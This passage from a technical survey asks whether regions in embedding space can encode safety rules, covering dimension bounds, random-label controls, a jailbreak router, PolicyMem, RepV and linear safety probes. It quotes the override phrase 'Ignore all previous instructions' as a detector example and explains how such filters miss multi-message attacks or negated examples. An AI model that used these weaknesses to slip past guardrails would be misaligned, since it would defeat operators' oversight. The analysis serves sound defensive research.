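A fixed list of labelled texts also allows an exact test. A polytope that contains all the permitted vectors and none of the forbidden ones exists if and only if no forbidden vector is a weighted average of permitted ones. If a forbidden vector is such an average, every convex region around the permitted vectors contains it. If it isn't, some half-space excludes it while keeping all the permitted vectors, and one such half-space per forbidden vector is enough to build the polytope. Cube corners always pass, because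 Lacerda and colleagues proved that the convex hull of a set of corners contains no other corner. For real embeddings, a linear program can check each forbidden vector. A failure rules out every convex permitted region for that encoder. A pass is weaker evidence because it covers only the listed texts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a short list will usually pass even if its labels are random.

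## How many distinctions a space can hold

If the number of coordinates in an embedding, $d$, is too small, no arrangement of the texts gives every rule its own boundary. If $d$ is large and there are few labelled texts, a boundary exists for any labelling, even a nonsensical one, so finding a boundary does little to prove that it encodes the rule.

### A lower limit on dimension

The work on small spaces comes from document search. A search system embeds a query as a vector $w$ and returns the $k$ documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with $w$. With a threshold set just below the $k$-th score, the returned documents are the ones in a half-space. A rule's half-space picks out forbidden texts in the same way, so a limit on which sets of documents queries can retrieve also limits which rules half-spaces can encode.

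Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved such a limit. Suppose $n$ texts have vectors of length 1. Suppose also that for every subset of $k$ texts, some query vector of length 1 scores each member at least $2\gamma$ above each non-member, where $\gamma$ is the margin. Then

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

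The proof counts how many query vectors fit in the space. Take two different subsets $S$ and $T$, a text $i$ that is only in $S$, and a text $j$ that is only in $T$. The query vector $u_S$ scores $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above $j$, and $u_T$ does the reverse. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ \ge\ 4\gamma$$

Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so $u_S$ and $u_T$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ balls fit, and there must be one for each of the $\binom{n}{k}$ subsets.

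A collection of 1,000 texts has about $2.6\times10^{23}$ subsets of 10, and the natural logarithm of that number is 53.9. With $\gamma=0.1$, the denominator is $\log 11$, or 2.40. Dividing gives 22.5, so the space needs at least 23 dimensions. For a million texts, the minimum rises only to 52.

The bound is only a minimum, so a space that meets it may still be too small. To find the practical limit, Weller and colleagues left out language and let an optimiser move the query and document vectors freely. They required every pair of documents to be retrievable ($k=2$) and added documents until the optimiser failed. A hundred documents needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound gives only 4. A cubic curve fitted to these small cases puts the limit at about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096.

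### Margins, and the reply

These extrapolated limits seem to come from the loss function used in training rather than from the embedding space. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two loss functions. The usual contrastive loss gave similar results to the original. With a sigmoid loss, which scores each query-document pair separately, the optimiser succeeded in about five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

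Five is also the theoretical minimum for $k=2$, by a construction from 1985. The construction gives each document its own number $t$ and places it at $(1,t,t^2,t^3,t^4)$. The dot product with a query vector is then a polynomial of degree four in $t$, with the query vector's entries as its coefficients. To retrieve two documents, the polynomial must be positive at their numbers and negative at all the others. That takes at most four changes of sign, and a polynomial of degree four can have four roots. The same argument gives $2k+1$ dimensions for subsets of $k$, however large the collection. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the dimension needed depends on $k$ and not on the number of documents.

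However, for pairs from 1,000 documents, Bangachev and colleagues could guarantee this construction a margin of only about $4\times10^{-14}$, which ordinary rounding would wipe out. Margins matter for rules because, if $w$ has length 1, a verdict is certain to survive any rewording that moves the text's vector by less than the margin.

Their main theorem covers the margins one would want in practice. Even with unlimited dimensions, the best possible margin when every subset of $k$ must be retrievable is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, or 0.16 for $k=10$. Nearly all of that margin is available in a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log n$, and a matching lower bound shows that this growth rate is essentially the best possible. A collection a thousand times larger therefore needs more dimensions, but far fewer than a thousand times as many. An engineer can't use the theorem to choose the number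 of dimensions, because its constant is large and grows steeply as the desired margin approaches the maximum. A margin of 0.16 also gives little protection. It would guarantee nothing about Cao's paraphrase of the polar bear headline, which was 0.60 away from the original.

This ceiling also weakens the most worrying figures from the original bound. Wang and colleagues show that the score gap can't exceed roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ in a large collection. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is impossible in any number of dimensions once $k$ is above about 25. Weller and colleagues calculate that subsets of 1,000 out of a million documents need at least 3,296 dimensions at $\gamma=0.1$, which is more than Google's encoder has, but no encoder could reach that margin for subsets that large.

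### Encoders that don't use the room

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test for real encoders. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two correct documents, both from the same pool of 46, so the queries cover nearly all of the pool's 1,035 possible pairs.

The encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their top 100. On a smaller version with only the 46 documents, the best encoder found less than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and answered every query correctly.

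Scores rose with dimension, but freely optimised vectors solved the 46-document version in just 12 dimensions, so too few dimensions don't seem to explain the low scores. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to unfamiliar material (few real documents are long lists of unrelated items) and a mismatch between cosine similarity and what counts as a correct answer here. When S, Agarwal and colleagues trained encoders on part of LIMIT, the share of correct documents that appeared in the top ten rose from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% by training on similar queries about other things, and had concluded that unfamiliarity wasn't the problem. The two teams disagree about how far training helps, but neither result shows that dimension is the obstacle on LIMIT.

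Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested this most directly in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026). They froze the document vectors and solved for the best query vector for each query, ignoring its wording. On LIMIT, a perfect vector existed for every query. They then trained an encoder with 2,560 dimensions to produce query vectors from the wording. It found all of the correct documents for its 700 training queries, but only 6.8% of those for the 300 queries it hadn't seen. A method that computes $w$ from the text of a rule could likewise fail to find a half-space that exists.

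Learning an encoding can fail for computational reasons. Wikum and colleagues construct a search task in which the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A small network can solve it perfectly, but any learner that sees the training data only through averages, as ordinary gradient training does under certain conditions, needs exponentially many averages to beat guessing. The task is contrived, and an algorithm that works through individual examples solves it quickly.

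Geometry sometimes limits the distinctions an embedding space can hold. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) give explicit sets of queries and documents for which a single vector per text must be exponentially large, while several vectors per text can stay small. On ANDOR, a benchmark they built from these sets, training improved single-vector encoders only marginally.

### A policy of a few dozen rules

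The lower limit on dimension applies when every subset of $k$ texts needs its own boundary, but a policy needs far fewer boundaries. Thirty rules pick out thirty subsets, so in the packing argument only 30 balls have to fit instead of $10^{23}$, assuming that no rule forbids everything another rule forbids. With $\gamma=0.1$, the minimum is $\log 30/\log 11$, which rounds up to 2 dimensions.

Thirty dimensions are enough to encode thirty rules. Each rule can have its own coordinate, with each text at $1/\sqrt{30}$ on the coordinates of the rules that forbid it and at $-1/\sqrt{30}$ on the others. Every vector then has length 1, each rule is a half-space with its threshold at zero, and the margin is 0.18, whatever the rules forbid and however many texts there are. An encoder with 3,072 coordinates has about a hundred times as many as this requires. If it can't support a policy of this size,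 the reason is almost certainly where it places the texts.

Dimension becomes a real constraint when the list of rules isn't fixed in advance. If a company embeds its documents once and lets every customer block any ten files for any team, the embedding has to separate arbitrary subsets of the documents, which is the case the bound covers. Rules that combine several facts can also multiply the boundaries needed, unless code applies the rules' logic.

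### When any labelling fits

So for most policies the more pressing danger is too much room. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways a flat boundary can split $n$ points in $d$ dimensions:

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to $d+1$ points in a flat of $d-1$ dimensions. For four points in the plane, it gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the missing two separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, as in a rule that requires a warning exactly when a reply states a dose.

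When $n$ is at most $d+1$, the sum equals $2^n$, so a flat boundary can produce every labelling. A half-space has $d+1$ adjustable numbers, the $d$ coordinates of $w$ and the threshold $b$. Requiring $w\cdot x-b$ to equal 1 for each forbidden text and −1 for each permitted one gives $n$ linear equations in these numbers. If the points are in general position, the equations always have a solution when $n\le d+1$.

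Two hundred labelled texts in 4,096 dimensions are far below this limit. Every one of the $2^{200}$ possible labellings has a boundary that fits it perfectly, including labellings chosen by coin flip. Using several thousand texts doesn't remove the problem. By Cover's formula, random labels are separable about 98% of the time for 8,000 texts, exactly half the time for 8,194, and about 1% of the time for 8,400.

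Polytopes are even more flexible. Many encoders scale every vector to length 1, which puts all the points on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it. A polytope can therefore contain any number of permitted texts and exclude any number of forbidden ones, as long as no forbidden text has the same vector as a permitted one.

If a boundary perfectly separates the fitted cases, the encoder hasn't given any forbidden text among them the same embedding as a permitted one. But this doesn't show that the boundary follows the rule, because a separating boundary would have existed however the cases were labeled.

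*Curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern recognition blog 37steps, objects that Cover's count treats all labellings as equally probable, when real ones aren't. The count alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting failure. Labels that follow a rule may line up with directions the encoder already uses, and then a boundary fitted to 200 texts can work well on new ones. But a perfect fit to the 200 doesn't show whether the labels line up in this way. On BRIGHT, a set of search tasks that require reasoning, the larger encoder that Wikum and colleagues trained found 98% of the correct documents for its training queries and 25% for new ones.

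### The random-label control

A random-label control shows how much of a good fit comes from the capacity to fit arbitrary labels. The engineer keeps the vectors, shuffles the labels so that the share of forbidden texts stays the same, and fits the region again with the same settings, including any search over layers or thresholds. Repeating this about twenty times gives a range of scores for shuffled labels. If the shuffled labels also reach 100% on the training texts, then 100% on the real labels is no evidence that the region encodes the rule.

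When labels are shuffled for the control, all paraphrases of a text should get the same label. Otherwise the boundary has to separate near-identical vectors, which makes the control harder than the real task and the real fit look better than it should. It also helps to shuffle the held-out labels in the same groups. A region fitted to shuffled labels should then do no better than chance on held-out texts. If it consistently does better, near-copies of training texts have probably leaked into the test set.

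When both fits are perfect, their margins can still differ. If 200 vectors are all perpendicular, every evenly split labelling has a best margin of $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07. Real embeddings aren't perpendicular, so the engineer has to measure the margin for shuffled labels on the actual vectors. A margin several times larger for the real labels would suggest that the encoder's arrangement of the texts is related to those labels.

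Reducing the dimension makes training accuracy informative again. If the engineer compresses 4,096 coordinates to 20 without looking at the labels, the chance that some flat boundary can separate 200 randomly labelled texts falls below one in $10^{30}$. However, the compression may discard the distinction the rule needs.

The control detects memorisation, but it doesn't show whether a boundary is based on the right pattern. If "mg" appears in every forbidden training text and no permitted ones, a boundary based on "mg" will easily outperform its shuffled copies and also do well on held-out texts from the same source. Detecting this error requires testing on minimal pairs or on texts from a new source, where a probe's accuracy can fall sharply.

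## Building a region from the text of the rule

An encoder can turn a rule's wording into a vector before anyone has labelled any cases. Several methods build a region from that wording, or from a short list of examples that illustrate it, so that a new rule might need few or no labelled texts.

### Nearness to examples

The simplest method embeds some example violations and flags any text that lies close to one of them. *vLLM Semantic Router* includes a rule of this kind. For examples $t_1,\dots,t_k$ and a text $x$, it fires when

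$$\max_i \cos(x,t_i)\ \ge\ \theta$$

The software embeds the examples in advance, so checking a new text takes one run of the encoder (a median of 15 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU) and $k$ dot products. If all vectors have length 1, each example defines a half-space with $w=t_i$. The flagged region is the union of these half-spaces, and the permitted region is a polytope with at most one facet per example.

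vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025), a post from the same project, also lists the mean similarity as an option. For vectors of length 1, the mean of the dot products equals the dot product with the mean example, so this option reduces the whole list to a single half-space. That suits examples that resemble each other. If ten examples are all perpendicular, a text identical to one of them scores only 0.1.

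Choosing $\theta$ is hard because a lower threshold would catch more paraphrases but also more texts that merely share a subject. The router also has a cache that reuses an old answer when a new query is similar enough to an earlier one. With the threshold at 0.92, the cache matched every exact repeat but only 60–80% of paraphrases.

The router's contrastive rule tries to deal with this by adding a list of harmless examples. It looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety instructions. The bad list $J$ contains phrases such as "Ignore all previous instructions", and the good list $B$ contains ordinary requests such as "Help me write an email". The score is

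$$\delta(x)=\max_{j\in J}\cos(x,j)-\max_{b\in B}\cos(x,b)$$

and the rule fires when $\delta(x)\ge\theta$, with $\theta=0.10$ by default. A message with similarity 0.62 to its nearest bad example and 0.45 to its nearest good one scores 0.17, so the rule flags it.

The condition holds if some bad example $j$ satisfies $x\cdot(j-b)\ge\theta$ for every good example $b$. Each bad example has its own polytope, with up to one facet per good example, and the flagged region is the union of these polytopes. With enough examples, this region can be very intricate, so its shape is unlikely to limit how well it matches the rule.

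The threshold $\theta$ is a more serious limit, because a value that works for one encoder can fail for another. *vLLM Semantic Router* argues that the subtraction makes $\theta$ robust across encoders, but subtraction cancels only a constant that an encoder adds to all its similarities, not a difference in their spread. If one encoder gives a message similarities of 0.80 and 0.50, the score is 0.30. An encoder whose similarities all fall between 0.7 and 1 might give the same message 0.90 and 0.82, and a score of 0.08 is too low to trigger the rule.

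Even with one encoder, minimal pairs can make the rule miss a listed bad example. An engineer who wants to permit the negation of a bad example would naturally add the negation to the good list. But in Cao's test, one encoder gave a headline and its negation a similarity of 0.94. With such a pair on the two lists, the bad example scores at most $1-0.94=0.06$, so the rule would no longer flag even an exact copy of it. Lowering $\theta$ to 0.05 would restore that match, but even a slight rewording could bring the score below the threshold.

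To catch attacks spread over several messages, the router can score every user message in a conversation and keep the highest score. This catches suspicious messages that a check of only the latest one would miss, but not attacks in which every message stays below the threshold. It also adds false alarms. If 1% of harmless messages cross the threshold, independently of each other, about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 user messages will contain at least one that does. The paper's evaluation gives the latency of its embedding checks but no detection or false-positive rate for the contrastive rule, so how well the rule works in practice is unknown.

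### Why nearness to a rule mostly measures topic

Embedding the rule itself, without examples, raises a different problem, because the dose rule describes a kind of text and the metformin reply is an instance of it. They share a broad subject but few specifics. Metformin and milligrams appear only in the reply, and prescriptions and clinicians only in the rule. A refusal such as "I can't state the dose of a prescription drug unless you're a verified clinician" complies with the rule but repeats most of its words, so an ordinary encoder would probably place it closer to the rule than it would place the metformin reply, which violates the rule.

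Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues (2023) studied this gap between descriptions and instances in *Description-Based Text Similarity*. They found the text embeddings of the time inadequate for finding texts that fit an abstract description. When they trained a different encoder on matching and non-matching pairs obtained by prompting a language model, nearest-neighbour searches from a description improved significantly.

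Using examples of violations avoids part of the problem, because one stated dose resembles another more than it resembles a rule. But the encoder still determines which kinds of resemblance affect the result. The metformin reply resembles other replies that state doses, but it also resembles its own negation and other sentences about metformin. Measuring shared words has a similar weakness. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a word-overlap guardrail that flagged all 123 replies in which a model had correctly quoted or reused a harmless text at the user's request.

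### Compiling a rule into a subspace

PolicyMem, the system in which each written policy has its own entry, doesn't rely on the distances that an off-the-shelf encoder provides. Bei and colleagues train one network to turn a policy's text into a set of directions and, at the same time, train the encoder to place violations along those directions. The system works in five steps:

1. A small language model (Qwen2.5, with either 0.5 or 3 billion parameters) reads the policy's description and pools its hidden states into one vector, called the anchor.
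2. A second network, the compiler, turns the anchor into eight vectors in a separate space with 256 dimensions. A standard procedure then makes them perpendicular and gives each one length 1. These vectors are the columns of a matrix $U$, and they span the policy's subspace.
3. The same language model reads the user's query together with the reply. Another small network maps the result into the 256-dimensional space and scales it to length 1, which gives a vector $z$.
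4. For each policy, the system computes the energy $e=\|U^\top z\|^2$.
5. A verdict module receives a seven-number summary of all the energies and outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

The energy is the squared cosine of the angle between $z$ and the subspace. It is 1 if $z$ lies in the subspace and 0 if $z$ is perpendicular to it. If the subspace were the horizontal plane in three dimensions, $z=(0.6,0,0.8)$ would have energy 0.36, the squared length of its horizontal part. In PolicyMem's space, the average energy of random directions is 8/256, or about 0.03. In a sample of 400 unsafe replies, the mean energy was 0.618 for the policies that annotators had marked as violated and 0.098 for the others.

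The energy is the same for $z$ and $-z$ because squaring removes the sign. A subspace therefore can't separate opposite directions, which are the easiest ones for a half-space through the origin to separate. If an encoder placed "states the dose" and "denies the dose" at opposite ends of one direction, the energy wouldn't reflect the distinction, even though a probe could easily detect it.

Training can work around this by turning the vectors of permitted cases until they are nearly perpendicular to every subspace. PolicyMem's training encourages this by giving permitted cases a "none of these" option to match. But Bei and colleagues prove that the energies of two cases under the same policy can differ by at most the sine of the angle between their vectors. For a pair with cosine similarity 0.94, that limit is 0.34, well short of the average gap of 0.52 between violated and other policies.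 The trained network would have to move such a pair much further apart to give the two cases clearly different energies.

The summary limits the system more severely, because the verdict module receives only seven numbers and not the conversation or the policies' names. The numbers are the highest energy, the second-highest, the mean, a measure of how evenly the energy is spread, the gap between the top two, one minus the highest, and the square root of the highest. The last three can be calculated from the others, so the verdict depends on four independent numbers.

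This design lets the number of policies change, but it prevents one entry from acting as an exception to another. Suppose "states a prescription dose" and "the user is a verified clinician" were separate entries. Energies of 0.9 and 0.1 would describe a violation, while 0.1 and 0.9 would describe a clinician asking about something else. Both pairs have the same summary, so they get the same verdict. A rule and its exceptions must therefore share one subspace, unless an engineer replaces the verdict module with code that reads each energy by name.

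### Detection scores

Bei and colleagues tested PolicyMem on five safety benchmarks. They trained a separate model for each benchmark and one pooled model for all 77 policies. The table gives their F1 scores for unsafe replies, for the 3-billion-parameter versions. F1 combines the share of unsafe replies that a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and equals 1 when there are no errors.

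| Benchmark | Policies | PolicyMem, separate models | PolicyMem, pooled model | Best comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 14 | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.865 (GuardReasoner) |
| WildGuardMix | 13 | 0.744 | 0.757 | 0.792 (MD-Judge) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 20 | 0.885 | 0.878 | 0.878 (NeMoGuard) |
| BingoGuard | 11 | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.966 (WildGuard) |
| SafeRLHF | 19 | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.938 (Nemotron) |
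| Average | | 0.887 | 0.880 | 0.863 (WildGuard) |

These are good results for a small model. The 3-billion-parameter version takes 28 milliseconds per case, about a third of Llama Guard 3's time, and the stored subspaces for all 77 policies take up 0.6 MB. The order of the policies doesn't affect PolicyMem's energies, so shuffling them changed the top-ranked policy for none of the unsafe cases, compared with 28.3% when a language model read all the policies in one prompt.

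The lead over other systems is harder to interpret because PolicyMem trained on each benchmark's own training data, whereas the guard models ran as released. Some of the advantage may come from learning how each benchmark's annotators label borderline cases. On WildGuardMix, whose training data WildGuard's developers assembled, PolicyMem's separate model scored slightly below WildGuard and well below MD-Judge.

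### How much the rule's text contributes

PolicyMem starts from the text of its policies, but its pooled model also learned from about 228,000 labelled cases. Three of its four training objectives use labels. One rewards correct verdicts, and the other two reward high energy for the violated policies. The fourth objective pushes the subspaces apart. None of the four measures whether a subspace matches the meaning of its policy's text. With this many labels, the compiler could in principle use each anchor only as an arbitrary identifier and learn the policy's content entirely from the cases.

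New policies provide a better test, because the compiler has to produce their subspaces from text alone. Bei and colleagues added the 20 policies of Aegis 2.0 to the memory without giving the system any labelled Aegis cases. Detection of unsafe replies reached 92% of the level achieved with joint training. Attribution, or identifying which policy a reply violates, was much worse. Its mean average precision was 0.271, on a scale where 1 means that the violated policies always rank first. A random ordering of 20 policies would average about 0.18 if one of them was violated. Qwen3-8B, a general language model prompted to do the same task without further training, scored 0.518 on Aegis. With 50 labelled examples per policy, PolicyMem's attribution rose to 93% of the jointly trained level.

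The system detected unsafe replies well but was poor at identifying the rules they broke, which suggests that it recognised unsafe replies in general rather than violations of particular rules. Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. The researchers trained the system on four benchmarks, left the fifth's policies out of its memory, and ranked the fifth's replies by their highest energy under the remaining policies. The average AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.958 when the system had trained on all five, so it could separate safe from unsafe replies almost as well without the relevant rules. The benchmarks cover many of the same harms, and unsafe replies may also share general features that the encoder learns to detect.

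These two experiments use different measures, so they don't show exactly how much the Aegis text added. A direct comparison would measure detection on Aegis in the same way just before and just after inserting its policies. Retraining with each policy's text attached to another policy's labels would show whether the wording matters in the fully trained system. If neither detection nor attribution got worse, the text would be serving only as an identifier.

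The dose rule would be a harder test than any of these benchmarks, whose policies are broad categories of harm, such as violence, hate and privacy violations. By most standards, a reply giving the usual dose of metformin is harmless, so a general signal for unsafe content wouldn't help, and the system would have to rely on what the rule forbids.

The compiler also has to preserve the distinctions made by a rule's small words. Bei and colleagues prove that the largest possible difference between two policies' energies for the same case equals the sine of the largest angle between their subspaces. If "Do not state the dose of a prescription drug" and the same sentence with "except in fiction" have nearly the same anchor, the compiler will tend to give them nearly the same subspace, and then no case can receive very different energies under the two rules. An encoder that is insensitive to exceptions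 would therefore cause errors both when it embeds the rule and when it embeds the case.

Adding a policy can also change the overall verdict, because the summary covers the whole set of subspaces. Training on examples of the new policy then updates the shared encoder and compiler, which moves every existing subspace. After the system had learned all five benchmarks in sequence, its F1 score on the first four was on average 1.6% lower than it had been just after learning each one. An operator who adds a rule this way needs to retest the old ones.

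The number of policies matters too, though less than one might expect. A 256-dimensional space can hold at most 32 mutually perpendicular subspaces of eight dimensions each, so PolicyMem's 77 have to overlap. Despite the overlap, detection dropped only when Bei and colleagues gave each policy 32 dimensions.

### Letting a language model read the rule

In another approach, a language model first compares the text with the rule, and the result is then embedded. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) does this to check robots' plans against rules such as "Yield to pedestrian". The language model gives a verdict on the plan and explains it. A text encoder turns the plan and the explanation into 1,536 numbers, and a small network compresses these to ten. A flat boundary divides the resulting space. The rule affects the vector only through the explanation, because the encoder doesn't receive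 the rule's text.

For training, the researchers paired each of 15 rules with a formula in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "whenever there is a pedestrian, do not move next". A model checker, a program that determines whether a plan satisfies a formula, then supplied the correct verdicts for 400 plans. The boundary separates plans by whether the language model agreed with the model checker, not by whether they comply with the rule. Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" if the two agreed, even when the plan breaks the rule and the language model correctly rejected it.

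RepV's region therefore encodes when the language model is likely to be wrong. RepV keeps the language model's verdict if a new plan falls on the "agree" side and reverses it otherwise. In one example, the language model classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The plan's vector was closer to the centre of the "disagree" group (1.10) than to the centre of the "agree" group (1.25), so RepV reversed the verdict, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied.

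RepV's accuracy was at least 95% in a driving simulator and on a similar wheeled robot, and at least 90% on a legged robot and a drone that hadn't appeared in training. It beat the comparison methods by up to 15%. But the language model in that comparison was GPT-4.1-nano, while RepV's set-up is described as using o1-mini. The paper doesn't report o1-mini's accuracy without the boundary, which would show how much the region adds.

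RepV also attaches a "probabilistic guarantee" to each verdict, which was 97.1% in the pedestrian example. The guarantee is an estimate of how often plans within a given distance of a group's centre belong to that group, based on 400 further plans with known answers. The estimate is valid only if new plans come from the same distribution as those 400, which is doubtful for a different robot with different rules. It also averages over every plan up to the given distance, so it can be too high for plans near the edge. Suppose 95 of the 100 nearest plans belong to the group, and all five exceptions are among the outermost ten. A new plan at the edge would get a guarantee of 95%, although only half of the plans at about its distance belong to the group.

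This approach loses much of the speed that makes regions attractive, since each check takes about 2.5 seconds, most of it spent running the language model. It also needs a formal version of each training rule, and no model checker can determine whether a sentence states a dose.

### Guarantees that assume the embeddings are right

Phadke (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Semantic Geometry for Policy-Constrained Interpretation*, that its framework "provably prevents" unsupported approvals. The framework embeds each piece of evidence, such as "credit score: 680", as a vector of length 1. The admissible region contains every direction reachable by adding these vectors with non-negative weights. A policy assigns each point on the unit sphere a value from 0 to 1, and the system picks the highest-valued point in the region. It makes no decision if that value is below a threshold or if no open hemisphere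 contains all the evidence vectors, which Phadke interprets as a contradiction.

By the main safety theorem, loosening the policy can never lead the system to an interpretation outside the admissible region. This is true only because the system never searches outside the region. The theorem doesn't show that the region contains only interpretations the evidence supports. That depends on the encoder. Phadke assumes that the evidence vectors can be extracted reliably, and notes that poor embeddings weaken this assumption.

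The test for contradictions depends heavily on this assumption. Any two vectors fit in an open hemisphere unless they point in exactly opposite directions. The headline and its negation in Cao's test were about 20 degrees apart, so they would pass the hemisphere test as consistent evidence. In Phadke's proof, any angle above 90 degrees is a contradiction, but two vectors 120 degrees apart still fit in an open hemisphere.

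According to a second theorem, adding evidence never enlarges the admissible region. But under the definition above, adding a vector either enlarges the region or leaves it unchanged. The proof in the appendix works because it uses a different region, the set of points within a fixed angle of every evidence vector.

The experiment concerns mortgage applications. Its strictest policy requires a loan of at most 80% of the property's value and a credit score of at least 700. The loan record already contains the ratio and the score, so two comparisons in ordinary code would apply the policy exactly. The framework instead has to recover them from a point on the sphere, but the encoders Opitz and Michail tested often put simple quantities in the wrong order.

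Phadke reports that no approved loan was later bought back because of defects, and describes this as a result on 100,000 loans. But the published approvals and rejections add up to 200 loans for each policy, with at most 159 approvals. Zero errors in 159 approvals is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.9%, slightly above the 1.8% rate of the better of the two conventional classifiers in the comparison.

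## Fitting a region to labelled cases

Software can also learn a boundary from texts that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. The labels are then its only source of information about the rule. If the rule makes an exception for verified clinicians but none of the labelled replies went to one, the fitted boundary has no information about that exception. Most work of this kind uses hidden states.

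### One direction

The simplest method averages the vectors of the forbidden texts to get $\mu_1$, averages those of the permitted texts to get $\mu_0$, and sets

$$w=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad b=w\cdot\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}$$

This half-space flags any text whose vector is closer to the forbidden average than to the permitted one. An operator would usually then adjust $b$ to get an acceptable false-positive rate.

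The difference between the class means is a poor guide when texts also vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose the means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, and within each class the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The second coordinate separates the classes better, although its difference is smaller. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by using $w=S^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Here it divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.5, 4) instead of (2, 1). With a threshold midway between the means, the plain difference misclassifies 27% of texts and the corrected one 13%.

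In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) use the corrected direction to choose a layer. At each layer, they compute the direction from 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts and measure how well it ranks another 100 prompts. They keep the layer with the highest AUROC and train an ordinary half-space on its vectors. When they compared this layer with every other, its AUROC was always within 0.015 of the best.

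The choice of layer may matter less than the choice of model. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy varied by about three percentage points between layers and eight between models. Later layers tended to do better in models trained to follow instructions, but not in the one base model they tested.

Ermellino and colleagues compared their half-spaces with guard models on several benchmarks. These are some of the F1 scores:

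| Test set | Half-space on Llama-3.2-3B | Half-space on BERT-base | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.875 |
| Law | 0.979 | 0.909 | 0.801 |
| Code | 0.964 | 0.752 | 0.647 |
| Messaging on social media | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.699 |
| Prompt injection | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Implicit toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.744 | 0.688 | 0.668 |

The lower scores are weaker than they look. On a test set that is half unsafe, a filter that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667, so 0.744 would be a modest improvement over that. Like PolicyMem, the half-spaces were also trained on each benchmark's own examples, which gave them an advantage.

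"A single direction" here means one per setting, because the researchers fitted a new direction for each domain and each of 16 other languages. In those languages, the half-spaces on Llama-3.2-3B scored between 0.75 and 0.84. The researchers acknowledge that a single direction only partly captures subtle harm, such as implicit toxicity.

They also tested BGE-base, a contrastively trained text encoder. With one of the two fitting methods, it scored lower on all 12 policy test sets than BERT-base, which was trained to fill in missing words. Contrastive training therefore doesn't guarantee better separation of safe and unsafe prompts.

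Ermellino and colleagues argue that the direction is causal as well as predictive. They subtracted $\alpha w/\|w\|$ from the vectors of unsafe prompts and ran the same classifier again, and nearly all the verdicts flipped to "safe". But the subtraction lowers the score $w\cdot x$ by exactly $\alpha\|w\|$, so this must happen for any half-space, even one fitted to random labels. The random directions they used for comparison had little effect because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to $w$. To test whether the language model itself uses the direction, one would have to pass the altered hidden state through the model's remaining layers and see whether its answers change.

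### The linear representation hypothesis

The hope that one direction is enough rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which proposes that a language model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the vector for a yes/no concept so that adding a positive multiple of it to the hidden state makes the concept more probable.

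The way a language model produces its output gives one reason to expect this. If $h$ is the final hidden state and $u_y$ is the vector the model stores for token $y$, the probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $e^{h\cdot u_y}$. The log of the odds between two tokens is therefore

$$\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y')}=h\cdot(u_y-u_{y'})$$

which is linear in $h$. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to underlying concepts, with a proof for a simplified model of how text arises. There is also experimental support. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes linear representations of place and time, a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and concepts related to trustworthiness that become linearly separable early in training.

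This argument is strongest for distinctions that affect which words come next. Whether a reply breaks one hospital's dosing rule may have little effect on the next word, unless the prompt mentions the rule.

A concept can also be stored linearly without being readable by a half-space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear storage from linear readability. Suppose one coordinate stores two yes/no facts, each coded as 0 or 1, as $x=f_1+2f_2$. The storage is linear because each true fact adds a fixed amount, and the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3. The condition $x>1.5$ holds exactly when $f_2$ is true, but $f_1$ is true at 1 and 3 and false at 0 and 2, so no threshold can separate its true cases from its false ones.

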